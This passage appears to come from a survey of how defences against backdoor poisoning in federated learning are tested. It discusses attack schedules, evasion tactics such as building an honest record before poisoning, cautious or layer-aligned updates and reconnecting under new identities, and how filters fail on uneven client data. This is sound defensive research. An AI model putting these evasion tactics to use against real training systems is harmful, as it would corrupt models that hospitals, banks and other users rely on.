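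BaFFLe checks each merged model against earlier models, which it assumes are clean. Andreina and colleagues included these early attacks to see whether poisoning before the defence was running would spoil that comparison. They switched the defence on at around round 500 and poisoned the model roughly every 15 rounds from about round 530 to round 680. BaFFLe missed only one of these later attacks, on FEMNIST, so the early poisoning seems to have done little lasting harm.

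Many other tests start from a converged model. Dao and colleagues begin their CIFAR-10 attacks at round 2,001, which gives the attacker good conditions for a lasting backdoor. Starting late is reasonable for systems that keep training after release, but it leaves out the period when a stateful defence has few records and honest updates change quickly. Poisoning only the early rounds also has a weakness, because the model may forget the backdoor without any help from the defence. Running the same schedule under FedAvg would show how much of the recovery is due to forgetting.

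Attacks early in training can also do harm because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, people may start using a model before it converges if it is already accurate enough.

Backdoor accuracy can drop and then rise again even if the attacker sends nothing more, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw after the single-shot attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker's low learning rate had produced a backdoored model very close to the shared one, and few of the models around the backdoored model contained the backdoor. Honest training first moved the shared model away from the backdoored one, but later often led to a model with the backdoor again. A tester who stopped during the dip would wrongly conclude that the model had recovered.

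Twelve of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed report no results from purely honest training after the attack. Success during the attack shows how strongly repeated poisoning can influence the model. Measuring the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds it survives after the attack, requires a period without poisoned updates.

### Honest behaviour followed by attack

An attacker can earn a good record before poisoning if the defence tracks clients' behaviour over time. Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, tested this with attestedFL, a defence that tracks each client's updates. In their "pretence" attack, malicious clients behave honestly for a fixed number of rounds and then start poisoning. In their "randomised" attack, each malicious client keeps an honest and a malicious model and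 switches between them at random.

The effect depends on how the server uses its records. Suppose honest updates get a suspicion score of 1, poisoned ones get 5, and the server rejects a client when its average score exceeds 2.

| Client's behaviour | Server averages the whole history | Server averages the last ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons from the start | Rejected at the first update | Rejected at the first update |
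| 50 honest updates, then poisons every time | Rejected at the 17th poisoned update | Rejected at the third poisoned update |
| Poisons every fifth update | Never rejected | Never rejected |

The version with the shorter memory detects the delayed attack sooner, but neither version detects the client that poisons every fifth update, because that client's average never exceeds 1.8. A tester who used only clients that poison from the start would find no difference between the two versions.

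An attacker needs about 500 rounds to build up a record of 50 honest updates if the server selects each client once in ten rounds, but only 50 if every client takes part in every round. Delayed attacks are therefore a bigger concern for federations of hospitals or banks, where every client usually takes part, than for large phone networks.

One part of attestedFL compares a client's performance on a small dataset held by the server with that client's earlier performance. Al Mallah and colleagues report that this check improved accuracy by 7% to 67% across the continuous, pretence and randomised attacks. But these attacks were untargeted, and the check might not detect a backdoor that leaves main-task accuracy intact.

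Their one targeted test gives some reason for doubt. Another part of attestedFL, which checks whether a client's model is converging, improved accuracy by only 1%, because the attackers were training steadily towards their own goal. Two other parts did detect the attackers, but the test measured accuracy and does not show how well the backdoor worked.

Al Mallah and colleagues also varied when continuous attacks began, using a small model that inferred from phone location data how ten people in Montréal were travelling. The model recovered better from attacks that began at epoch 30 than from those at epochs 130 and 190. This agrees with the backdoor results on early forgetting, but the experiment was small and measured only accuracy.

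### Schedules for a live test

No single schedule can expose all these weaknesses. A live test of a defence against backdoors should include at least the following.

| Schedule | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random selection over a long window | Whether small errors add up at a realistic rate of participation |
| One poisoned round near the end of training, with and without enlarged updates | How much harm one missed attack does, and whether the defence works only against enlarged updates |
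| The same number of poisoned updates, first in consecutive rounds and then evenly spaced | The effect of timing alone |
| A round with four or more attackers, set up on purpose | Whether a filter fails when attackers form a group or outnumber the assumed f |
| Poisoning from the first round | Whether a stateful defence copes without records |
| Honest behaviour, followed by continuous or occasional poisoning | Whether a good record protects an attacker |

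A period of honest training should follow each attack, and each schedule should also be run under FedAvg to confirm that the attack works without a defence.

Random selection makes comparisons between defences noisy unless the tester controls it. With ten malicious clients out of 100, a third of runs have no attacker in the final round and a quarter have two or more, which can change the final ASR considerably. The tester can avoid this by drawing the clients for every round in advance and using the same list for each defence. If a defence bans clients permanently, the list will no longer match the clients that take part, so the tester should also record how many poisoned updates reached the server in each round and how many it accepted.

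## Telling attackers from honest clients with unusual data

Outlier filters are less reliable when clients' data differ, because honest updates then spread out and some can be further from the middle than a poisoned one.

### A threshold on similar and dissimilar data

Suppose the attacker in the ten-client example sends the cautious update of −0.14, and the server rejects any update too far from the round's median. With similar data, the honest clients send the same nine updates as before. With dissimilar data, each honest update is seven times as far from 0.10, so the honest average is still 0.10.

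| | Similar data | Dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates | 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 | −0.25, −0.11, −0.04, 0.10, 0.10, 0.17, 0.24, 0.31, 0.38 |
| Largest honest distance from the median | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Attacker's distance from the median | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Honest updates rejected with a limit of 0.20 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Honest updates rejected with a limit of 0.23 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

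When clients have similar data, any limit between 0.05 and 0.24 separates the attacker from everyone else. When their data is dissimilar, any limit that catches the attacker also rejects at least two honest clients, a false rejection rate of 22%. Accepting every honest client requires raising the limit to 0.35, which would let the attacker send −0.25.

A limit that adjusts to each round still fails when clients have dissimilar data. Suppose the server rejects any update whose distance is more than three times the median. With similar data, the limit is 0.075 and the server rejects only the attacker's update. With dissimilar data, the limit rises to 0.525 and the server accepts every update, including the attacker's.

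*FedSurrogate* tested AlignIns, which filters out updates with unusual directions, on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. When all clients had the same mix of classes, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 0.3% for each of three attacks. When the data was uneven (Dirichlet parameter 0.5), the ASR was 87.8% for an ordinary backdoor and 93.2% for Neurotoxin, but only 1.0% for a trigger split among the attackers. But uneven data does not always help the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues needed more malicious clients to break FLAME on uneven data than on even data.

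### Simulated and natural splits

Clients' data can differ in the mix of classes, the appearance of the inputs and the amount of data (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Breaking the Illusion*). A Dirichlet split varies the mix of classes and, in some versions, the amount. It assigns images within a class at random, so one client's cat photos look much like another's. This leaves out the differences that come from people having their own handwriting, cameras or habits.

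Splits by writer or user include these differences, but the tester can't adjust their size to find where a defence fails, and it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure. Testers can also weaken a natural split by pooling several people's data in one client. Ye and colleagues assigned the writers in FEMNIST to clients at random. If they divided the roughly 3,500 writers in BackFed's version among 100 clients, each client would hold about 35 people's handwriting, and much of the variation between writers would average out.

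This may be one reason why most defences in Ye and colleagues' study succeeded on FEMNIST, although they suggest the task is just easy. Khan and colleagues had found that FLDetector caught no attackers on FEMNIST, but they used untargeted attacks, so the results are not directly comparable.

Testing at a single value of α can't show how a defence handles uneven data. On CIFAR-10, FLAME worked at α = 0.5 but stopped working once α fell below 0.4. Testing only at 0.5, a very common choice, would have missed this.

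α also doesn't measure every difference in clients' data that can affect a defence. FLAME also worked when each client held exactly two classes, but failed at α = 0.1. The class mixes are almost equally uneven in the two cases, since two random images from one client belong to the same class about 50% of the time in the two-class split and 55% at α = 0.1. But the two-class split gives clients similar amounts of data, while Ye and colleagues' Dirichlet method leaves about one client in ten with less than a tenth of the average at α = 0.1. They found that an attacker with little data produces an update that looks more ordinary to FLAME, which could explain the failure.

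Other papers don't use α. *FedBAP* (2025) uses a parameter h, which equals 1 when the clients' data are identically distributed, whereas α has to approach infinity for that. It found that most existing defences got worse as client data became less alike. *Buffer is All You Need* (2025) points out that earlier defence papers that tested non-IID data often covered only a few kinds of it.

### Nine defences on uneven data

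Ye and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested nine filters on six datasets, using the split-trigger attack DBA. The server selected 25 of 100 clients per round, 30% of the clients were malicious, and those clients poisoned 20% of their data. Besides an IID baseline, there were six simulated settings:

- two or three classes per client
- a Dirichlet class mix with α = 0.1 or 0.5
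- different amounts of noise added to each client's images
- different amounts of data per client

They counted a defence as successful if it kept the ASR below 20% and reduced main-task accuracy by no more than three points. Success generally required a detection rate above 95%. The table covers the four settings with uneven class mixes, mainly on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Where it failed | ASR when it failed |
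|---|---|---|
| FLAME | α = 0.1 | 91.9% |
| FreqFed | α = 0.1 | 93.5% |
| FLDetector | α = 0.1 | 96.3% |
| FLShield | α = 0.1 and two classes per client | Above 93% |
| FoolsGold | All four | Above 92% |
| FL-Defender | All four | Above 95% |
| CrowdGuard | All four | Above 90% |
| FLTrust | Nearly everywhere | Above 92% |
| Multi-Metrics | Nearly everywhere | Usually above 90% |

FLTrust, which compares each client's update with one the server trains on its own clean data, typically caught only 45% to 55% of the malicious clients. Ye and colleagues judged FLDetector more leniently than the other defences. It needs several rounds of history before it starts filtering, and by then the backdoor is already in the model, so they used its detection rate instead of the attack success rate.

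These filters fail for different reasons, depending on what they measure. FoolsGold and FL-Defender use the model's last layer, which changes with a client's mix of classes as well as with a backdoor. FLDetector predicts every client's update using the same estimate of how the shared model is changing, and that estimate fits poorly when clients' updates move the model in different directions.

CrowdGuard has trouble telling honest models from backdoored ones because an honest model trained mostly on one class tends to predict that class, much as a backdoored model tends to predict the attacker's target. Its poor result contrasts sharply with the perfect detection that Rieger and colleagues report, also on unevenly divided CIFAR-10. Their tests started from a single well-trained checkpoint and used a different attack, and it is unclear which of these differences mattered. Still, the contrast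 shows that a defence's robustness to non-IID data can depend heavily on other test conditions.

Ye and colleagues also found that weaker poisoning was harder to detect. With two classes per client, FoolsGold failed when attackers poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded when they poisoned 40% or 50%. FLAME failed when attackers trained for one pass over their data but succeeded when they trained for three or more. A tester who has attackers train for more passes than honest clients may therefore be making the attackers easier to detect.

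The defences ranked differently on LOAN, a natural dataset of loan applications divided by US state into 51 clients. These clients had similar shares of each outcome but different amounts of data and different kinds of applicant. Only FoolsGold and FL-Defender succeeded on LOAN, though both had failed whenever the class mix was uneven. FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield, the best three in the simulated settings, failed on it. The type of data and the model also differed from the image tests, but anyone choosing a defence for a bank using results from Dirichlet splits of CIFAR-10 would have chosen badly here.

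Ye and colleagues conclude that filters of this kind are too unstable to rely on against backdoors. They still recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield where client data differ only mildly, which is hard to reconcile with the LOAN results. Defences also failed for reasons other than uneven data. On CINIC-10, a larger and more varied set of photographs, almost every defence failed, and FLShield failed even when the data were IID.

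### The attackers' own data

Testers usually describe how they divided the data among all the clients but say less about which data the attackers hold, which can affect whether a defence detects them. FoolsGold, for example, looks for clients whose updates resemble one another. It missed the attackers when each had its own uneven mix of classes, because their updates no longer looked alike.

Ye and colleagues then tried the opposite arrangement. Each honest client held a single class, and the attackers all held unusual images from the same source that they had deliberately mislabelled. Honest clients now had almost nothing in common, while the attackers still resembled one another. FoolsGold was the only one of the nine defences to succeed.

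FLDetector relies on honest clients being more predictable than attackers, and FLShield relies on honest models making smaller errors on clean data. Both assumptions were reversed because the shared model learned more from the attackers, who agreed with one another, than from the honest clients, who did not. The attackers became more predictable, and their models appeared to perform better.

Ye and colleagues point out that FoolsGold's success is fragile because attackers could add random noise to make their updates less alike. A tester should therefore state whether attackers share data or hold it separately, how much each has, and whether their mix of classes resembles that of the honest clients. Otherwise, the same defence could stop an attack in one test and fail to stop it in another, and readers would not know why.

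### Results without a central server

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compares IID and non-IID data directly, but in decentralised federated learning, which has no central server. Each client keeps its own model and exchanges it with a fixed set of neighbours, so a filter runs separately on every client and covers only that client's neighbours. In the main test, each of the 20 clients had ten neighbours, and three of the clients were malicious. The reported ASR is that of the worst-affected honest client, so it isn't comparable with the ASR of a single shared model.

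In tests of 13 defences on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, three attacks succeeded more often when the clients' data was non-IID. Moving from IID data to α = 0.5 raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 57% to 74% for IBA, from 33% to 52% for A3FL and from 22% to 35% for Neurotoxin.

These averages combine two quite different datasets. IBA already reached an average of 79% on CIFAR-10 with IID data, and no defence held it below 67%, so uneven data could add little. On GTSRB, its average rose from 35% with IID data to 65% with uneven data. The table shows the change on GTSRB for five defences, with the IID result first.

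| Defence | Neurotoxin | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 6.0% → 77.3% | 4.9% → 85.1% | 4.6% → 84.1% |
| Multi-Metrics | 28.6% → 81.0% | 6.7% → 80.1% | 8.3% → 83.3% |
| FLAME | 10.6% → 6.4% | 4.7% → 36.4% | 10.0% → 67.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.0% → 11.5% | 42.0% → 39.0% | 66.7% → 66.4% |
| Norm clipping | 35.7% → 29.1% | 58.2% → 52.7% | 80.6% → 74.6% |

Multi-Krum and Multi-Metrics, which keep the clients that are closest together, went from stopping most of the attacks to stopping none of them. Trimmed mean and norm clipping hardly changed, probably because neither relies on identifying honest clients. But both were already failing to stop two of the three attacks much of the time.

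The paper's sweep of α complicates this picture. Against A3FL on GTSRB, Bouchiha and colleagues report that FLAME and Multi-Metrics kept the ASR between 3% and 6% for values of α from 0.3 to 1.0. In the main comparison, at α = 0.5, the ASR for the same attack and dataset was 36.4% with FLAME and 80.1% with Multi-Metrics. They don't explain the discrepancy, but a shorter attack in the sweep could account for it. If so, the attack's length affected the ASR more than α did.

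### Who pays for false rejections

A filter that stops the backdoor can still reject some honest clients much more often than others. In Subramanian and colleagues' six main experiments with FedMAST, five client partitions (each the share of the data that one client holds) made up 6.5% of honest clients' appearances but 33.2% of rejections of honest clients. FedMAST rejected these clients 69.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall, which implies a rate of about 10% for the other honest clients.

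They also varied α under the attack that aligns its updates with honest ones layer by layer. At α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the ASR stayed between 1.74% and 2.21%, while the false rejection rate ranged from 24.36% to 29.37%. In a round with seven honest clients, FedMAST would reject about two of them. The five worst-affected partitions in each run had rejection rates of 81.8% to 92.6%, so the model learned very little from them directly.

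Subramanian and colleagues say that stronger heterogeneity leads to more false rejections, but their figures don't show a steady trend. They report that at α = 0.3, five clients made up 8.27% of honest appearances and 28.26% of false rejections, and that FedMAST rejected these clients 83% of the time. Those numbers imply an overall false rejection rate of about 24.3%, at the bottom of the range, although 0.3 is the most uneven setting. The rate in the main experiment, at α = 0.9, was almost the same (23.75%).

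The clients that FedMAST kept rejecting didn't have unusual class mixes either. On average, their largest class made up 43.3% of their data, compared with 45.9% for all clients. Some other feature of their updates must have led FedMAST to reject them.

Part of the explanation may be how FedMAST uses its record of small changes. It flags clients whose scores exceed both a fixed minimum and the 85th percentile among clients it has seen at least five times. It can therefore flag up to about 15% of these clients even if none is malicious. Because each score is a running average, FedMAST is likely to flag the same clients from round to round.

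Main-task accuracy barely registered any of this. In the run at α = 0.3 it was 95.74% before the attack and 95.26% at the end. Several features of such a test can hide the cost:

- Few clients bear it. If five of 100 clients each lost 20 points of accuracy, the average over clients would fall by only one point.
- Opposite errors cancel out. With dissimilar data and a limit of 0.20, the server in the ten-client example rejects four of the nine honest updates, but the remaining five average 0.114, close to the true 0.10.
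- The test images are the standard CIFAR-10 test set, not examples of what the rejected clients hold.
- A Dirichlet split gives each client a random sample of the images in a class, so other clients can usually supply what the model would have learned from a rejected one.

A simulated split is especially misleading when only one client holds a certain kind of data. If the server rejects the only hospital that treats a rare disease, no other client can replace its data. Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on FEMNIST and reported an attack success rate of 0.14% and accuracy of 85.15%, but they don't give a false rejection rate for it. That rate, broken down by writer, would be more informative than results for another value of α in a simulated split.

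A backdoor can also affect some honest clients more than others. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) measured the attack success rate separately for each honest client. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the rate averaged 86.12% among the worst-affected quarter of honest clients.

### Whether separation is possible

Researchers disagree about whether better filters could solve this problem. A general limit applies to any filter:

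detection rate − false rejection rate ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance between the distributions of poisoned and honest updates, including anything else the server records about them. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If d = 0.3, no filter that rejects 10% of honest updates can catch more than 40% of poisoned ones. The dispute is about how small d becomes when clients' data differ.

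Ye and colleagues think the difference between attackers and honest clients with unusual data can become too small for any filter to detect. In their extreme case, each honest client holds a single class that other clients may never have seen, and each attacker gives a false label to images that are equally unfamiliar, so nobody else can check either label. They infer that every filter must fail once clients' data differ enough, and that better measurements would help only marginally.

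The argument is convincing for a backdoor whose trigger is a natural but rare kind of input, because an honest client could hold such data. It is weaker for an artificial trigger, such as a coloured square, which honest clients have little reason to associate with one class. FoolsGold's success shows that d was not close to zero even in the extreme case, at least until the attackers disguised their similarity. The failures at α = 0.1 are evidence against only nine particular filters.

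The more optimistic researchers want the server to use more than one kind of evidence. *Defending the Edge* (2025) argues that a filter needs several independent measures of behaviour to catch attackers without mistaking unusual clients for them. It also accepts that some poisoned updates will get through and accumulate, so the aggregation rule must limit their effect. *Buffer is All You Need* models uneven data as a small expansion of the cluster of honest updates in every direction. If the expansion is small, it leaves a gap between honest and malicious clients that a trained detector can learn to use. In the ten-client example, the expansion was large enough to close the gap.

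Using client histories is the best-supported of these ideas, since FedMAST's record of small changes caught most of the layer-aligned updates that its other scores missed. But FedMAST also rejected about a quarter of honest updates.

*FedSurrogate*, from May 2026, claims to avoid most of that cost. In each round the defence finds the five layers where clients' updates disagree most in direction and clusters the clients using only those layers. It then uses a score averaged over past rounds to remove suspicious clients from the trusted group and to rescue clients it has wrongly suspected. (The paper says that honest clients score high on this measure, but its algorithm rescues those with low scores, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.)

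The table gives the range over three attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate | 99.0–99.8% | 5.2–9.1% |
| FLAME | 99.8–100% | 31.9% |
| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% |
| FoolsGold | 58.0–99.3% | 32.5–42.1% |
| AlignIns | 30.5–35.0% | 40.3–42.2% |
| FLShield | 12.0–12.5% | 5.4–9.3% |

FedSurrogate's false rejection rate was below 10% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100. Each test used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and every client took part in all 100 rounds. The only non-IID setting was α = 0.5. Malicious clients poisoned 30% of their data and trained for five passes, compared with two for honest clients.

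These conditions favour the defence. The server gets a complete history of every client, which it would not have in a phone network. The extra training should also make the attackers easier to spot, judging by what Ye and colleagues found when they varied the amount.

The comparison with FLAME is also less informative than it looks, because FLAME's false rejection rate probably reflects its minimum cluster size more than any difference in the clients' data. The rate was between 31.4% and 32.0% on all four datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits to 100 kinds of photograph. FLAME searches for a cluster containing more than half of the clients, which means at least 11 out of 20. If it kept only 11, all of them honest, it would reject five of the 16 honest clients, or 31.25%.

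FedSurrogate did worse against an attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, its false rejection rate rose to 16.4% and its detection rate fell to 95.5%. The false rejection rate also depends on a threshold that the researchers chose using CIFAR-10. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced false rejections from 24.7% to 3.7% without reducing detection. An operator with unfamiliar data and no labelled attackers could not measure these rates to choose a threshold.

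*DROP* (2025) proposes a defence that tries to dilute the poison as well as detect it. It reports that the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 kept fluctuating under this defence even when client data were only moderately uneven.

FLAME, FreqFed and FLDetector broke down at α = 0.1, but the sweep for FedMAST stopped at 0.3, and *FedSurrogate* reports no results on data more uneven than α = 0.5. Running both newer defences at 0.1, with attackers who train no harder than honest clients, would show whether histories and layer-by-layer evidence help filters work on more uneven data. Repeating the test on FEMNIST with one writer per client would show whether the result depends on how the researchers divided the data.

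## What happens after an update is rejected

A rejection can affect later rounds in two ways. The attacker may learn from it and change the next update. Even if the attacker learns nothing, the rejection changes the next model and, if the defence is stateful, its thresholds and records.

### What the attacker finds out

An attacker can learn about a rejection from an explicit notice, from being shut out of later rounds, or from the next shared model. In the ten-client example, the weight goes to 0.90 if the server accepts the malicious update of −1.90 and to 1.10 if it doesn't, so an attacker who receives the next model can be fairly sure what happened. With the cautious update of −0.14, the two results are 1.076 and 1.10, and ordinary variation among the honest clients could hide the difference.

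A tester has to decide how much of this the attacker may see.

| What the attacker learns | What a successful defence shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It stops an attacker who plans everything in advance | Whether it stops one who adjusts |
| The next shared model | It stops an attacker with the information any returning client gets | Whether notices or bans would help the attacker |
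| The decision on each update | It holds even when the attacker can try out updates on the server | How much of the attacker's information a real system would reveal |

Giving the attacker no feedback after a rejection suits a phone network in which the server rarely selects the same phone twice. For hospitals or banks, the natural choice is to let the attacker see the next global model, since these participants receive it in every round. Published attacks have used such feedback or learned from simulated training, so the tester should also say whether the attacker may practise in simulation beforehand.

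A defence that fails against an attacker who sees every decision may still work when the server sends no notices of its decisions. The same caution applies to results from tests with a fully informed attacker.

None of the studies of BaFFLe, FedMAST, AGSD, Coward and reconnecting clients varies what the attacker learns about rejections while holding everything else fixed, so they can't show how much this feedback helps. A tester could measure it by running the same attack twice, giving the attacker the true decisions in one run and randomly shuffled ones in the other. If the attacker does no better with the true decisions, it has learned nothing useful from them.

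### How BaFFLe judges a merged model

BaFFLe, the defence by Andreina and colleagues, asks clients to check each new shared model. With its usual settings, a round works as follows:

1. The server merges the updates into a candidate model and picks ten clients at random as validators.
2. It sends them the candidate and the last 21 models it accepted.
3. Each validator runs these models on its own data. For every class, it measures how many images of that class the model gets wrong and how many other images the model wrongly puts in that class.
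4. The validator calculates how these errors changed from each accepted model to the next, and from the last accepted model to the candidate.
5. It gives the latest change an outlier score, which is high if the change is far from its nearest neighbours compared with how close together they are. If the score is above the average for the last five accepted models, the validator votes to reject.
6. If at least five validators vote to reject (the quorum), the server discards the candidate and starts the next round from the last accepted model.

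The server can also vote if it holds suitable data. BaFFLe checks only the merged model, so a rejection also discards the work of every honest client in the round. With ten malicious clients out of 100 and random selection, a version of BaFFLe that caught every poisoned round would discard two thirds of the training. The main test doesn't show losses on this scale because the attacker poisoned only three of the 30 rounds in which the defence was running.

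Malicious clients can also serve as validators. The quorum must be higher than their number so that they can't reject good models by themselves, but low enough that the honest validators who notice an attack can reach it. In the worst case that Andreina and colleagues describe, half of the honest validators overlook a poisoned model. They estimate that BaFFLe can tolerate three malicious validators out of ten in that case. But only three or four of the seven honest validators would object, so the poisoned model would be accepted under the usual quorum of five. The estimate comes from a calculation, not from a test with validators who lied.

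### BaFFLe's adaptive test

In the adaptive test on CIFAR-10, the attacker knew the validation method, the history length and the quorum, and prepared updates that passed the check on its own data. Andreina and colleagues report that BaFFLe detected 95% to 100% of these updates. The miss rates depended on who voted and how the training data were split between the clients and the server.

| Data held by clients / server | Missed by clients alone | Missed by server alone | Missed by both together |
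|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 95% / 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% / 1% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

These rates look like one and three misses out of nine attempts. If so, a row with no misses could still have a true miss rate of up to about 28%. Chance may also explain why, in the 99% / 1% split, the clients alone missed 11.1% of the ordinary attacks but none of the adaptive ones.

An attacker that tests an update on its own data can wrongly predict whether the validators will accept it, because they hold different data. Suppose the poisoning makes the model misclassify an extra 3% of trucks. An attacker with ten pictures of trucks will probably see no extra mistakes, while a validator with 200 should see about six. The attacker can keep the model accurate only on the images it holds. It would have a greater advantage over the validators if clients' data were more alike.

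The attacker made this check before sending an update and did not learn from repeated rejections. The 95–100% figure is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who tries again after each failure. BaFFLe would give such an attacker clear feedback, because the server sends every validator the models it recently accepted, and a malicious validator could see whether a poisoned model was among them.

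### How decisions change the defence's records

BaFFLe compares each candidate model with models the server accepted earlier, so one mistake can affect later decisions. Other stateful defences have the same problem. Suppose a server rejects any update more than 0.20 from a baseline, and after each round sets the baseline to the average of the updates it accepted. If the server wrongly rejects an update, the average leaves that update out, which can change which updates the server rejects in the next round.

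The baseline starts at 0.10. To isolate the effect of the records, assume the nine honest clients send the same updates every round, using the similar and dissimilar data from the earlier example. The attacker always sends the lowest update the server will accept. After a few rounds, the values settle as follows.

| | Similar data | Dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without an attacker | 0.100 | 0.147 |
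| Baseline with the attacker | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Lowest update accepted, with the attacker | −0.122 | −0.157 |
| Honest updates rejected per round | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The lowest acceptable update starts at −0.10 with both similar and dissimilar data. With similar data, the accepted poison lets the attacker submit only slightly more extreme updates, because nine honest updates keep the baseline nearly fixed. With dissimilar data, the baseline drifts even without an attacker, since the server rejects more honest updates on one side than on the other. The attacker then shifts the baseline almost five times as far as with similar data.

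The attack also changes which honest clients the server rejects. With dissimilar data and no attacker, the server ends up rejecting the client that sends −0.11 and accepting the one that sends 0.31. With the attacker present, it does the reverse. A false rejection rate of three in nine would not show this change, even though the model would be learning from different people's data.

The length of the history also affects how many poisoned updates BaFFLe misses. On FEMNIST, it missed all of them with a history of ten changes between models, but none with a history of 20. On CIFAR-10, lengthening the history from 20 to 30 raised the miss rate for clients voting alone from zero to between 20% and 60%, depending on the data split. An operator can't assume that a history length chosen on one dataset will suit another.

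A server can protect its baseline by not updating it in suspicious rounds. When Subramanian and colleagues' FedMAST builds its history during training, it adds updates only from rounds it classifies as reliable, and only from clients whose suspicion score is no higher than the median. The history can therefore become out of date. Under the attack that aligns its updates layer by layer, FedMAST classified only three of the 181 attacked rounds (1.66%) as reliable. Under the split-trigger attack, it classified none as reliable. If the history goes that long without new updates, normal changes in honest updates could look suspicious.

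FedMAST's main CIFAR-10 experiments don't test whether accepted poisoned updates can shift the server's history, because that history was fixed. Only the records of individual clients continued to change.

### When rejections leave too little to learn from

Rejecting honest clients reduces the data that the model learns from, and rejecting malicious clients can too if they also hold useful data. The effect appears in tests of AGSD, a defence for servers that select clients at random, which Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024) propose in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*. In their main tests, 45 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round, so malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about a quarter of rounds. This defeats any filter that trusts the majority.

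AGSD instead uses a small set of images, usually 50 with correct labels. In each round, the server alters these images to confuse a provisional merged model, then runs every client's model on them. Backdoored models tend to assign many of the altered images to the same class with unusually high confidence. AGSD uses both signs to compute a trust index for each client, divides the clients into two clusters and chooses the one with the higher average index. It then leaves out any client in that cluster whose running trust score is not positive.

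On German traffic signs, AGSD reduced the attack success rate of an ordinary visible trigger from 100% under FedAvg to 5%, and the model's accuracy was 91%. When Ali and colleagues increased the share of malicious clients, accuracy fell because the model learned from fewer honest clients.

Uneven data caused a more serious failure. Ali and colleagues use a parameter α that increases as the data become more uneven, unlike the Dirichlet parameter. At α = 0.7, AGSD kept the ASR to 2%, but the model's accuracy was 9%, compared with 91% under FedAvg. A version of AGSD that used images from an unrelated dataset reached 54% accuracy and an ASR of 45%.

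According to the paper, poisoned updates occasionally got through and made training unstable. Accuracy then rose so slowly that it triggered the server's rule to stop training after a set number of rounds without improvement. A tester who reported only the 2% attack success rate would count the defence as a success, although the model was useless. The stopping rule also affects comparisons between defences, because a defence that slows learning may get fewer rounds of training.

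### Starting without a reliable history

AGSD and FedMAST both keep records of individual clients, but they begin with different evidence.

| | AGSD | FedMAST |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the start | 50 labelled images, or images from another dataset | A history of 50 attack-free rounds, or two warm-up rounds |
| Records kept | A trust score for each client | A baseline of accepted updates and several records for each client |
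| Test of the early rounds | Attackers behave honestly for 30 rounds, then poison | An attacker poisons from round 1 |

AGSD changes a client's trust score according to r, the client's trust index divided by the highest index in the round. The score rises by r if the client is in the chosen cluster and falls by 1 − r if it isn't. An honest client with r = 0.9 would gain 0.9 when chosen and lose only 0.1 otherwise, so an occasional false rejection does little lasting harm. A malicious client with r = 0.2 would lose 0.8 each time AGSD put it in the other cluster.

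Ali and colleagues tested whether attackers could build trust by behaving honestly for 30 rounds. AGSD accepted their honest updates, then detected the poisoned ones that followed and began lowering the attackers' scores. But under the usual settings, the server selects each client only about three times in 30 rounds. At r = 0.9, that earns an attacker a score of 2.7, which four rejected updates would wipe out. If every client took part in every round, the score would be 27, and wiping it out would take 34 rejections. The test therefore gives limited reassurance for federations of hospitals or banks.

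In another run, AGSD gave poisoned updates a higher trust index than clean ones for a few rounds near round 80. The malicious clients' trust scores rose and the honest clients' scores fell. The server still kept the poisoned updates out because its earlier decisions had already made the attackers' scores negative, but it didn't use the clean updates either. If the same failure had occurred while the attackers still had positive scores from behaving honestly, the server would have accepted their updates.

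In the run without stored history, FedMAST missed two of 100 poisoned updates, both in the warm-up rounds, when the attack success rate was near 20%. It had rejected 96.5% of the updates from the same type of attack when it had the attack-free history, so starting without a history did no obvious harm.

This was a fairly easy test of a cold start. Only one of the ten clients in each round was malicious, so at most two of the 20 warm-up updates were poisoned. FedMAST uses medians to describe normal behaviour, and two updates in 20 have little effect on a median. With four attackers per round, as in FedMAST's split-trigger test, eight of the 20 would be poisoned.

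FedMAST could also detect most updates from this attack by comparing clients within a single round. The history matters more against the layer-aligned attack, where removing it reduced the detection rate from 99.7% to 67.5% and raised the ASR from 1.2% to 5.7%. Running that attack from round 1 would be a better test of whether FedMAST can build a reliable history while someone is poisoning it.

### Clients who return under new identities

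A server that bans a client stops sending it new models, but the attacker may be able to reconnect under another name. In *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025) study excluded clients that return with a different attack. They propose a cryptographic identity check in which the server gives each client a secret key derived from its identity. A client that reconnects must use that key to answer a random challenge, so the server can recognise and refuse clients it has banned.

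Szeląg and colleagues simulate a server and 20 clients, using Krum and the trimmed mean to filter updates, and report that identity checks make training more robust against returning attackers. The check proves only that a client holds the key for a particular identity, so it doesn't stop someone from registering a second one. They expect the method to work best where identities are hard to change, as in some cloud systems. A group of hospitals could verify each member before it joins, but an app that accepts any new account would gain much less.

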